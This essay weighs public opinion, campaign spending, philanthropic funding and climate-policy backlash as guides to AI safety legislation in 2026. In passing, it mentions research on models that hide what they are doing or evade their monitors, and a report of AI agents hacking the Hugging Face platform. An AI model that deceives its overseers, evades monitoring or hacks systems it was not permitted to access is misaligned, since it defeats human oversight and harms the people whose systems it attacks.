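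Both networks then grew cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in late October, analyzed campaign filings and found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

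These election results don't clearly show what voters want from AI policy. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress, and the side opposed to data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But Republicans backed by either AI camp mostly lost, including an Alabama Republican whom the Public First network had helped through his primary, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost. A national swing to the Democrats, with voters angry about living costs and the Iran war, would produce this pattern of Republican losses even if nobody cared about AI.

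Dahl's doubt applies here. A new Democratic majority cannot infer from its victory that voters want an AI safety law, since they had many other reasons to choose Democrats. It can say only, based on polls, that most voters also support such a law.

The losses also don't show that the AI industry has become weak. Culpepper thought that business influence on low-salience issues comes more from lobbying and expertise than from campaign donations. A company that spends $5 million on a Senate race without success can still send engineers to explain to a committee why a testing rule is impractical. The campaign spending could have a different lasting effect by teaching voters that AI safety belongs to one party, which would weaken the agreement between parties that makes the polls persuasive. By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million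 attacking Democrats, while pro-AI groups had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

### The superintelligence bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes well beyond testing. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also counts any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds of system, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who broke the ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

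Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress at the time. The new Democratic majority may be friendlier, but Trump could veto the bill and many Democrats favor milder rules. McDaniel (2026) writes in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers are more willing to regulate AI than before but have no quick path to a law.

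The polls that supporters can cite for the bill are weaker evidence than they seem. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, and 63% preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation. But only 21% preferred the same ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. Many people apparently chose the ban over no regulation because they had no other way to support regulation. The 82% figure came from an agree-or-disagree question, and the statement would let companies go ahead once they showed they could control the AI, which the bill does not allow for superintelligence.

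A pause in AI development has somewhat more support, but still not a majority's. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Quinnipiac's two figures add up to 77% who want AI to slow down or stop, but it would be wrong to present that total as support for stopping.

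### Which policies the polls authorize

| Policy | Support | Is there a mandate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing safety-test results | 89% (Verasight) | Yes |
| Required independent standards or review | 86% (Quinnipiac University Poll); 65% to 22% over voluntary review (AI Policy Institute) | Yes |
| Federal power to block a dangerous system | 80% (Verasight) | Probably, if officials use it rarely |
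| Overriding state AI laws with no federal rules in their place | 16% (AI Policy Institute) | No, and voters oppose it |
| Halting development until safety can be evaluated | 30% (Quinnipiac University Poll) | No |
| Permanently banning superintelligence | No clear measure | No |

The policies with a mandate won large majorities in surveys by different kinds of pollsters, and voters in both parties supported them. They would cost an ordinary household little, so better questions about price would probably not overturn the result. They would also reduce catastrophic risk somewhat, even if many supporters are thinking of fraud or jobs. The mandate for letting officials block an AI system is more doubtful because the burden on the public would depend on how often they did it. Voters who like the power in the abstract might object when an agency withheld a model that could help their employer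 or doctor.

Public support gives Congress a mandate to pass some AI rules, but not to put them ahead of other issues. These polls don't show that voters want AI testing before cheaper health care, and the priority polls contradict that claim. A senator doesn't need the claim to vote for testing, because Congress passes many laws that few voters would put in their top ten. She can tell her constituents that they asked for required testing, but she would have to defend a vote for a halt as her own judgment of the danger, and they may reasonably vote her out for it.

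## May private donors fund what the public ranks low?

Voters can't remove the donors who pay for much of the work on AI catastrophe, as they can a senator who supports a halt they never asked for. Some of these donors have recently become far richer. Political theorists who study philanthropy think private power over public matters needs a justification, but they disagree about how far donors' power is justified.

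### Who pays for the work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who chairs it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in grants for 2025. Technical research on AI safety received $157 million of that, up from $46 million a year earlier. The rest went to AI policy, malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, housing campaigns and other causes. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that the organization was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

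When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that AI safety needs donors because competition pushes companies to spend too little on it. A company that builds a more capable system earns the rewards quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall mostly on other people. Coefficient also looks for neglected causes, but it measures neglect by how much philanthropic money a cause already attracts, so the public's ranking doesn't enter its calculation directly.

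Tuna and Alexander Berger, the chief executive, both spent years mostly on global health and at first doubted that AI was as urgent as their colleagues thought. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says she changed her mind as she watched AI progress and came to trust the colleagues closest to it. That is a reasonable way for a busy person to form a view, but it means a few program officers persuaded the people who control the money. Open Philanthropy has said that it holds no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

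Newer money comes from the AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic itself committed another 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the same valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026).

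It is unclear how much of this money will go to preventing catastrophe. Anthropic says its fund might, for example, help workers displaced by AI. The OpenAI Foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, but on jobs, community programs and curing diseases as well as "AI resilience". Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also warns that the totals depend on the share prices of two volatile companies.

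### What the critics object to

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, made the best-known democratic case against large foundations in *Just Giving* (2018). A foundation that makes bad grants has no customers to lose, as a company does, and no election to lose, as a politician does. Its grantees rarely complain, because they want the next grant. Foundations can also exist forever under their founders' instructions. Reich calls this a form of plutocratic power and points out that taxpayers subsidize it.

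The tax subsidy for charitable gifts can be large. Suppose an early employee of an AI company owns $1 million in shares that cost her almost nothing. If she sold them, she would owe about $238,000 in federal capital gains tax. If she gives them to a charity instead, she avoids that tax, and her deduction can save her up to $350,000 in tax on her other income. The government collects as much as $588,000 less than if she had sold the shares and kept the money, so other taxpayers can cover more than half the cost of a gift they didn't choose. Taxpayers cover a smaller share when a billionaire gives away most of a fortune, because deductions are limited each year.

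In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that giving can damage the relationship between donors and everyone else, even without the subsidy and even if every grant did good. Giving can be paternalistic, when donors trust their own judgment about what is good for other people over theirs. It can also subordinate citizens by making them depend on a rich person's goodwill for things they should be able to claim as equals.

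The charge of paternalism only partly fits donors who fund work on preventing AI catastrophe. Paternalism means deciding what is good for someone else, as when a donor tells a poor family how to spend a gift. A donor who pays for research on controlling AI is also protecting herself, her children and people in other countries, and she asks nothing of the voters who rank the danger low. Subordination is a more serious worry, but mainly for people in the field. A researcher who can work on AI safety only as long as one foundation approves of him has a strong reason to keep his doubts about that foundation's views to himself.

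Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that people in a democracy should decide together on the basic terms of their common life. If a donor settles one of those terms, she takes the decision away from everyone else, however wise her choice.

If Congress refused to pay for a federal agency that tests AI models, a billionaire might offer to cover the whole budget on condition that the agency test only for loss of human control. Taxpayers would save money, and the tests might prevent a disaster. But the billionaire would have decided which dangers the government looks for, and people who care more about fraud could not vote her out. On Lechterman's view, Congress should refuse the condition even if it agrees with the billionaire about the danger.

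### Discovery, freedom and duplication

Reich would keep foundations. He thinks their lack of accountability can be useful because it lets them run experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. Companies need a profit within a few years and politicians need results before the next election, but a foundation can spend 20 years on an idea that will probably fail. If the idea succeeds, the foundation can show the public the results, and a government can decide whether to adopt it. Reich calls this the discovery argument.

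Tuna makes nearly the same case. She says governments answer to voters and businesses to shareholders, while donors have more freedom to support work that might take decades or that appeals to few people. Coefficient's history with AI fits her argument well. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and in 2019 gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The first MATS class had five fellows. The program now trains several groups of about 100 each year and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

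But Reich compares a foundation's project to an experiment whose results citizens can judge, and growth isn't the kind of result he means. Citizens can see whether a new vaccine works, but if there is no AI catastrophe by 2040, they won't know whether the grants prevented it or whether it was never going to happen. Donors can partly address this by funding work with earlier results, such as tests of whether a method catches a model that hides what it is doing. Smith gives Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient helped to start, as an example of early funding that proved useful. It was one of two main groups OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

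Defenders of private giving also appeal to freedom. A billionaire may spend $100 million on a yacht without asking anyone, so it seems odd to object when she spends it on research that might save lives. This is a good defense of her right to give, but a weaker defense of the tax deduction, since she can be free to give without other people helping to pay. It also does little to justify gifts that buy influence over lawmakers, because buying a yacht gives her no power over how other people live.

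A further reply is that donors who followed the public's ranking would mostly repeat what governments already do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American health programs for older and poorer people, cost well over $1 trillion a year. If Coefficient gave them its entire $2 billion, their budgets would grow by less than 0.2%. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but perhaps not a majority of votes. He gave global health as another example, since the people it saves can't vote in American elections.

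This reply shows why donors need not copy the public's priorities, but it would apply to nearly any unpopular project. Someone who wanted to spend a fortune persuading Congress to abolish all AI rules could also call the cause non-majoritarian. A supporter of AI safety who accepts Berger's argument therefore has to let her opponents use it, or explain why some kinds of spending need more than an ethical argument and a willing donor.

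### Research, advocacy and government staff

Whether donors should defer to the public's ranking depends largely on what they fund. When they fund research, other researchers can check the findings, and legislators can ignore them. The donors affect which questions people study, but they don't make public decisions for anyone. The discovery argument applies best to this kind of funding, and the public's ranking gives donors almost no reason to hold back.

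Advocacy has a more direct effect on politics. Advocates are free to tell voters that their ranking is wrong, but money lets some citizens reach politicians far more than others can. If a donor pays 50 people to lobby for AI testing and nobody pays lobbyists to represent tenants, senators will hear far more about testing, whatever their constituents want. American tax law partly reflects this concern. It effectively bars private foundations from lobbying and limits how much other charities may do, but leaves them all free to publish research and educate the public.

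The critique is strongest when donors pay people who work inside government. A lobbyist works outside government and has to persuade an official who knows whom the lobbyist works for. A staff member reads drafts, suggests witnesses for hearings and writes the memo her boss reads before a vote. Her boss can overrule her, but a senator who has dozens of other subjects to follow will often rely on her.

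Berger describes a less troubling way for donors to supply expertise. He says that governments have struggled to retain staff at their AI safety institutes, and that regulators could later hire experts trained with philanthropic money. The government would then choose the experts, pay their salaries and be able to dismiss them. The donor would have increased the number of candidates, as a university does when it gives scholarships. By contrast, a donor who pays the salary of someone already working in a Senate office also helps decide which subjects the office has staff for.

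### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group. Some Horizon fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, and others worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which both play a large part in writing AI law.

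Critics told Bordelon that the fellows could steer Congress toward speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also feared licensing rules that would benefit the leading AI companies. Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, so the funder's views seemed to align with its founder's financial interests. AsiaOne reports that he and Tuna have since moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit from it personally.

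Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program did not promote any particular policy and that the host offices chose their fellows and directed their work. Open Philanthropy's spokesman described Horizon as a separate organization. Outside money for congressional fellows was not new. Since 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a program that places scientists in Congress. In December 2023, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for the association's AI fellows in Senate offices.

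These replies answer the accusation that donors were dictating policy. Bordelon had shown who paid the fellows and where they worked, but that is not evidence that a fellow changed a bill because Open Philanthropy wanted it. Members of Congress still decided how to vote, and they needed the fellows' help because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and few people who understand machine learning will work for a congressional salary.

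The replies don't answer a subtler objection, that free staff can shift a member's agenda. A House member may employ at most 18 permanent staff, so a fellow who costs the office nothing is a considerable gift. Suppose a member would hire a housing expert if she had to pay, but donors offer only AI experts. She takes one, and her office spends more time on AI and less on housing. Although the member chose freely and the fellow did nothing wrong, the donors' priorities have replaced some of her own, and voters who put housing first have a fair complaint.

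House ethics rules try to prevent conflicts of interest by barring fellows from duties that benefit their sponsor. This rule is easy to apply when the sponsor is Google. It is harder to apply to a charity that wants AI safety laws, because the charity gains no money when a fellow drafts one but does get what it exists to promote. The best solution would be for Congress to pay for such fellows itself, or to pool outside donations in a common fund and let each office choose the subject. Donors would then support expertise in general, without controlling which problems it is used on.

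### Did donors create the concern?

By 2026 the dispute had grown from a few dozen fellows to the whole effective altruism movement, which was behind much of the funding. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking the movement in September. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated an old blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had compared how bad the deaths of an adult and an infant are. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes accusations of alarmism and cult-like behavior.

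*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student-run Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated effort to build public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. If Wang is right, the alarm about AI that polls show is partly a product of donors' money, and advocates who cite those polls are citing opinions they helped create.

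Donors have paid people to spread concern about AI. Coefficient supports journalism about AI development and think tanks that propose policy, and Tuna says so openly. Public worry and safety funding grew during the same years, as one would expect if the charge were true. But AI also became much more capable and more widely used in those years, so the timing fits either explanation.

Other evidence counts against the charge that donors manufactured public concern. American donors spend mostly in the United States and Britain, but AI also rose in AXA's public rankings, which cover many other countries. People also tend to worry more about misinformation and job losses than about extinction, which is not what these donors would want, and anger about data centers has little to do with the literature on loss of control. A campaign that had manufactured public concern would presumably have produced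 more concern about catastrophe. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes critics who call the attacks a distraction from growing public worry about AI. Donors probably helped organize a concern that would mostly have existed without them, and they probably had more influence on which bills and experts Congress heard about.

Opponents of AI regulation have wealthy donors too. Leading the Future, which Andreessen helps finance, has an advocacy arm called Build American AI. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy that would override state laws. Here too, wealthy people were trying to build support for something few voters had asked for. If organized money discredits the case for AI safety, it also discredits the case against regulation. The donors behind Build American AI also stand to make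 money if they win, which is true of some safety donors but not most.

Neither side's funding shows whether its claims are correct. If others can repeat an experiment in which a model evades its monitors, the finding is equally accurate whether Coefficient or a university paid for it. Funding matters more when outsiders can't check the work, such as when an advocacy group decides which of its poll results to publish.

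### Disclosure, more funders and citizen panels

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. American foundations must list their grants in a public tax return, but this rule may not cover much of the new money. Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Anthropic says this structure will let the fund give to nonprofits or directly to people, and that it will not use any of the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Unlike a foundation, such a company does not have to publish its grants or pay out a minimum each year. The promise about lobbying covers only the fund, and Anthropic has backed a super PAC with other money.

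Many employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors the tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. The public can see which charities an account provider pays, but not which donor was behind a grant. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. Taxpayers therefore bear the cost of the deduction years before any charity benefits, and it's possible that none ever will.

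Full disclosure can also harm donors. In 1958 the US Supreme Court let the NAACP, a Black civil rights organization, keep its membership list from the state of Alabama because members had lost their jobs and been put in danger when their names were exposed. A sensible rule would exempt small donors but require any group that places staff in government, runs political advertising or publishes polls to name everyone who gives it more than, say, $100,000 a year.

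More funders would leave each one with less power. If the whole AI safety field spent roughly $275 million in 2025, an estimate based on its headcount, Coefficient's technical grants equaled more than half of that, although grantees spread some of the grant money over several years. A researcher Coefficient turned down had few other places to go. New donors will help him if they have different views, but if they made their money at Anthropic and ask Coefficient where to give it, they will give him much the same answer. Berger says Coefficient is not the "Anthropic Foundation", but Smith calls it a favorite of the company's executives.

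Donors who hold shares in AI companies may also avoid some projects. An Anthropic founder would lose a great deal if Congress halted AI development, so advocates of a halt could struggle to raise money even in a well-funded field. Skeptics who think the danger is tiny could struggle too, since donors who believed them would give to something else. A funder that wanted a variety of views could set aside a share of its budget for qualified people who think its main assumptions are wrong.

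Some donors have gone further and let other people decide how their money is used. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in grants to 208 community groups, which applied through an open call and may spend the money as they like. The foundation still chose the groups, whereas in 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn left that choice to a council of 50 residents, selected to reflect the country's population. The council met over six weekends, heard from experts and divided €25 million of her money among 77 organizations, and she could not veto its decisions.

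A panel like this would have trouble choosing between two proposals for detecting deception in AI models. It could do better under Christiano's division of labor, choosing the aims and leaving the means to experts. Coefficient might give such a panel 10% of its technical AI safety budget, about $16 million at the 2025 level. After hearing from specialists and skeptics, members would divide the money among work on loss of control, bioweapons, and fraud or job losses. Grantmakers would then pick the projects.

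The donor would have to commit the money in advance and let someone else organize the briefings, or the panel would depend on her goodwill in the way Saunders-Hastings criticizes. She would also have to accept that the panel's members might give very little to preventing catastrophe. Private donors have no duty to run such a panel before paying for research. The case for one is stronger when they fund advocacy, because they could then tell legislators what a group of informed citizens had chosen to support, and not only what a few rich people had chosen.

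## What happens when risk policy runs ahead of public priorities?

An AI law that a panel of informed citizens supports could still fail if other voters turn against it once it takes effect. Voters have little experience with costly laws against AI catastrophe, so the best evidence on how they might react comes from climate policy, where people also pay now to reduce a danger that many rank below living costs.

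### Wind turbines in Ontario and a car ban in Milan

In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed the Green Energy Act, which guaranteed companies a good price for renewable electricity and stopped local councils from blocking wind farms. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind power in their region. But more than 50 local groups campaigned against the turbines, and in the 2011 election the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority.

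In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes (2015) estimated how many votes the Liberals lost because of wind turbines. She compared how the Liberal vote changed between 2003 and 2011 in precincts with and without turbines, using 6,186 precincts of about 350 voters each in the 26 districts where companies had proposed or built wind farms. Towns could not refuse turbines, and companies built where the wind was strongest, so a turbine's location had little to do with the residents' politics.

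The provincial Liberals lost about 4 percentage points in precincts with a proposed turbine and 10 points in those with a working one. When Stokes used wind strength to predict where companies would propose turbines, she got similar results. The same voters barely punished the federal Liberal Party, which had nothing to do with the law, so they seem to have known which party was responsible.

The Liberals lost about 6,050 votes because of the turbines, less than 0.2% of all votes cast in the province. The government still stopped approving new wind farms after the election. Nine in ten people supported its policy, but few of them cared enough to defend it against the people living near the turbines who had changed their vote.

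In July 2018 Milan's center-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced that older, more polluting cars could no longer enter most of the city on weekdays. The people who lost money because of the ban were scattered across Milan. For *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,073 car owners there in 2021. They focused on 293 people whose diesel cars were covered by the ban. These owners reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's yearly income.

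Diesel owners may vote differently from gasoline owners even without a ban. To account for this, the researchers measured the difference among owners of slightly newer cars, which were all exempt, and subtracted it from the difference among owners of older cars, where only the diesels were banned. They estimate that the ban made affected owners 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, a right-wing populist party that had opposed it, in the May 2019 European elections. About 24% of the whole sample voted for Lega. The affected owners were reacting in advance, since the ban did not apply to their cars until October.

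The estimate is imprecise, ranging from about 9 to 18 points depending on what else the researchers took into account, and it relies on respondents' memory of a vote 20 months earlier. The affected owners had not turned against environmentalism, and were more interested than other drivers in giving money to a local clean-air group. The researchers also detected no loss of support among them for Mayor Sala's party, and he won reelection in 2021.

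### Costs that people expect

People can also oppose a policy that would leave them better off. France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per ton and had raised it to €44.60 by 2018. The government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022, but abandoned the plan in November 2018 after the Yellow Vests, protesters wearing drivers' high-visibility vests, blocked roads across the country.

A few months later, Douenne and Fabre asked more than 3,000 French people about a fairer version (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). The government would add a carbon tax of €50 per ton and pay back all the revenue in equal shares, €110 a year for each adult. Gasoline would cost 11 cents more per liter, so a couple with no other extra costs would come out ahead if they used less than 2,000 liters a year (€220 ÷ €0.11).

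Douenne and Fabre calculated from household budgets that 70% of households would gain. Only 14% of respondents thought their own would, and 10% approved of the plan. To test whether these beliefs affected support, the researchers also described versions that paid only poorer people, and randomly varied the income cutoff. Two people with the same income could therefore get different offers, one with a payment and one without. They estimated that being convinced of a personal gain raised someone's chance of accepting the tax by 50 percentage points.

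Giving people accurate information about the carbon tax, however, changed their beliefs only slightly, and opponents tended to accept bad news about it and dismiss good news. The protests probably made this worse, since about half of French people accepted a higher carbon tax in other surveys before and after the protests.

The German government made its 2023 heating law harder to defend by letting people learn the cost months before it settled the subsidies. A draft leaked that February would have required every new heating system to use at least 65% renewable energy from January 2024. About three-quarters of households heated with gas or oil. *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* (Kistinger, Kögel and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching an average house to a heat pump typically cost €20,000 to €53,000, including any renovation. Parliament passed a milder law in September,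 but the government did not publish the new subsidies, which covered 30 to 70% of the cost, until December 29.

Bavaria and Hesse held state elections in between. Kistinger and colleagues used census data on buildings to estimate how many people in each municipality the law would affect, and compared the election results with those in Lower Saxony, which had voted a year earlier. In the most affected municipalities, the conservatives gained 6.5 points and the far right 2.4, while the parties in the federal government lost 2.9. The opposition's gains remained when the researchers calculated them in other ways.

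Many Germans whom the law would barely have affected also opposed it. *Not in My Basement* (Bechtel, Blossey and Michel, 2026) reports a survey of 2,377 people. A third owned a home with fossil heating, but nearly half expected the law to affect them financially. Among voters for the far-right AfD, 37% owned such a home and 60% expected to be affected. Some respondents blamed the law for high energy bills, which had risen before anyone proposed it. Even the most popular redesign in the study did not win majority support.

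In July 2026, under a new conservative-led government, the German parliament replaced the law. taz's *Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz* (2026) reports that owners may again install gas and oil boilers without meeting the 65% rule, though from 2029 new boilers must burn a growing share of biofuel. The government's bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gebäudeenergiegesetzes* (2026), justifies the change on the grounds that the old rules had caused uncertainty and some were impractical. But a critic in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany adopts new heating energy rules amid widespread criticism* says the change also creates problems for people who had already planned investments under the old rules.

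### The public as a thermostat

Support for stricter policy can also fall because people have gotten what they wanted. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm. His model is a subtraction:

- Demand for more policy = preferred level of policy − actual level of policy

Suppose a typical voter would like AI rules with a strictness of 6 on a ten-point scale, and the current rules are at 2. Her demand for stricter rules is the difference, 4. If Congress raises the strictness to 5, her demand falls to 1, even though she likes the new law and her views haven't changed. If Congress raises it to 8 instead, her demand is −2 and she wants some of the rules repealed. An AI disaster might then raise her preferred level to 9, and she would want stricter rules again.

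Wlezien tested the model on American government spending. In yearly surveys, people said whether the government was spending too little or too much on defense and on five social areas, such as health and education. He compared changes in their answers with the money Congress approved between 1977 and 1991. When Congress approved more, demand for further increases fell. He expected this only where a policy is clear and people pay attention to it. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, his later co-author Stuart Soroka describes extending the analysis with him to many other kinds of spending.

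Most polls on AI rules measure demand while the federal government requires little of AI companies. If the model is right, the large majorities for stricter rules should shrink after Congress acts. That would be a backlash only if people wanted the new law weakened or repealed, though opponents will probably call it one. Pollsters will therefore need to ask separately whether people want the law weakened or repealed.

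Other political scientists think that policies often build their own support, as public pensions do when people come to depend on them. Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi (2019) contrast this view with the thermostat model and argue that choosing one or the other is too simple. Both effects can occur together, since a voter may become attached to a law while no longer wanting a stricter one.

### Policies that gained support

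Stockholm tested a congestion charge from January to July 2006. Drivers paid up to 60 kronor a day, about $8, to cross into or out of the inner city, and traffic across the boundary fell by roughly a fifth. Just before the trial, about a third of residents supported the charge. A narrow majority voted to keep it in a referendum that September, and within five years support had reached about 70%. Edinburgh held its referendum in 2005 without a trial, and residents rejected a charge by about three to one.

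Smoking bans followed a similar course. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in 2004. The psychologist Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers before the ban and again within a year after it. The share who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, even though the ban inconvenienced smokers most.

The Ontario government that lost votes over wind turbines also closed the province's coal plants, which had supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Smart Prosperity Institute (2020) reports that support for the closures stayed high afterward because people could see fewer days of smog. Doctors had also publicly backed the closures, whereas rural residents believed the turbines were making them ill.

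Some risk policies draw little resistance because most people hardly notice the cost. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few large companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, and consumers went on buying refrigerators much as before. Richer countries later set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and every country eventually joined. But the treaty was not far ahead of public opinion, since many Americans had stopped buying CFC sprays in the 1970s. And unlike the CFC makers, AI companies asked to give up more capable systems would have no obvious substitute to sell.

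### Why some policies survive

Visible burdens alone don't explain which policies provoke a backlash; visible benefits seem to matter too. Stockholm's congestion charge and Ireland's smoking ban both imposed obvious burdens, but within days people could see the emptier streets and smell the cleaner air. By contrast, a family that replaces its boiler never sees the climate damage it has prevented.

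Compensation seems to help, especially when it comes first. Stockholm added bus routes several months before it started charging drivers, while German homeowners went most of a year without knowing what subsidy they would get. In Milan, owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to switch to Lega than drivers the ban did not affect. Colantone and colleagues caution that the money may not be the reason, because owners had to apply for it. Stokes, who studied Ontario, suggested in LSE's *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (2015) that governments involve residents more and, if necessary, share wind farm revenue with them. But Canada's carbon tax was so unpopular that the government ended it for consumers in 2025, even though households received regular payments from it.

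Trust in government probably matters too, because a promised payment is worth little to someone who doesn't expect to get it. Bechtel and colleagues found that Germans who saw the heating law as government overreach were much more likely to oppose it. Swedes trust their government more than people in most countries do, which may have helped Stockholm. With so few cases, it's unclear how much of the difference trust explains. The sample is also biased, because researchers look for backlash where there has been a public fight, and governments rarely adopt a charge they expect voters to reject.

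### Testing duties, compute limits and a pause

A duty to test new AI models would fall on a handful of companies and might cost each household a few dollars a year, too little for most voters to notice. The rules on CFCs are similar in this respect. The companies would notice the cost, so the main danger to a testing law is that lobbyists quietly weaken it. Voters wouldn't see its benefits either, so it is unlikely to win supporters as the Stockholm charge did.

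The burden of compute limits, which cap the computing power companies may use for AI, depends on their design. A cap on the largest training runs would directly restrict only the few companies that can afford them. Rationing the computing power for running AI would affect anyone who uses it at work and could leave millions of people worse off. The German experience suggests that even a narrow cap could frighten people it would not affect. If a draft leaked under the headline "limits on computers", gamers might expect to lose their graphics cards. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting the exemptions in the first draft.

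A pause would cost more, but voters would feel it less if it stopped only new models. People would keep the AI tools they have, and a patient would not know which drug might have arrived sooner. Withdrawing a model already in use would be closer to Milan's ban, because people would lose a tool they relied on for work. The losses from a pause on new models would become easier to see over time, especially if companies in other countries kept releasing better ones.

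The Milan estimate gives a rough idea of how many people a policy could hurt badly before a politician who backed it lost her lead. In a state with two million voters, the senator gains a lead of 12,000 votes from the 1% who vote on AI policy. Suppose a pause costs some other voters as much as the car ban cost Milan's diesel owners, and 13.5% of them switch from her to her opponent. Each switch reduces her lead by two votes, so 6,000 switches would erase it. That would take about 44,000 people with large losses (6,000 ÷ 0.135), or 2.2% of voters. A testing rule would hurt far fewer people that badly, but a long pause could hurt that many if people lost their jobs or savings.

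Reversal would also do more damage to a pause than to a testing law. If Congress repealed a testing law after three years, developers could still use what the tests had taught them. Companies could resume training as soon as a pause of the same length was lifted, perhaps with better chips than before. Safety researchers would have gained time, but any improvement in safety would depend on what they had done with it.

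### Data centers and officials who lag behind

Officials can also fall behind the public, as many have on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of registered voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% like them. The share who dislike such officials is 75% among Democratic voters and 44% among Republican voters, only 14% of whom like them. Many states have nevertheless offered data centers tax breaks.

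Ontario's government could claim that most people wanted wind power in their region, but an official who approves a data center over the neighbors' objections cannot claim majority support. The practical constraint therefore applies to governments that promote AI as well as those that restrict it.

Residents who oppose data centers commonly complain about electricity bills, water use and noise, so most of this opposition is probably not about AI catastrophe. A data center of the same size that stored family photos would cause the same problems. Building the data center 200 miles away would satisfy a neighbor who objects to the noise, but it would give someone who fears losing control of AI no reason to feel safer.

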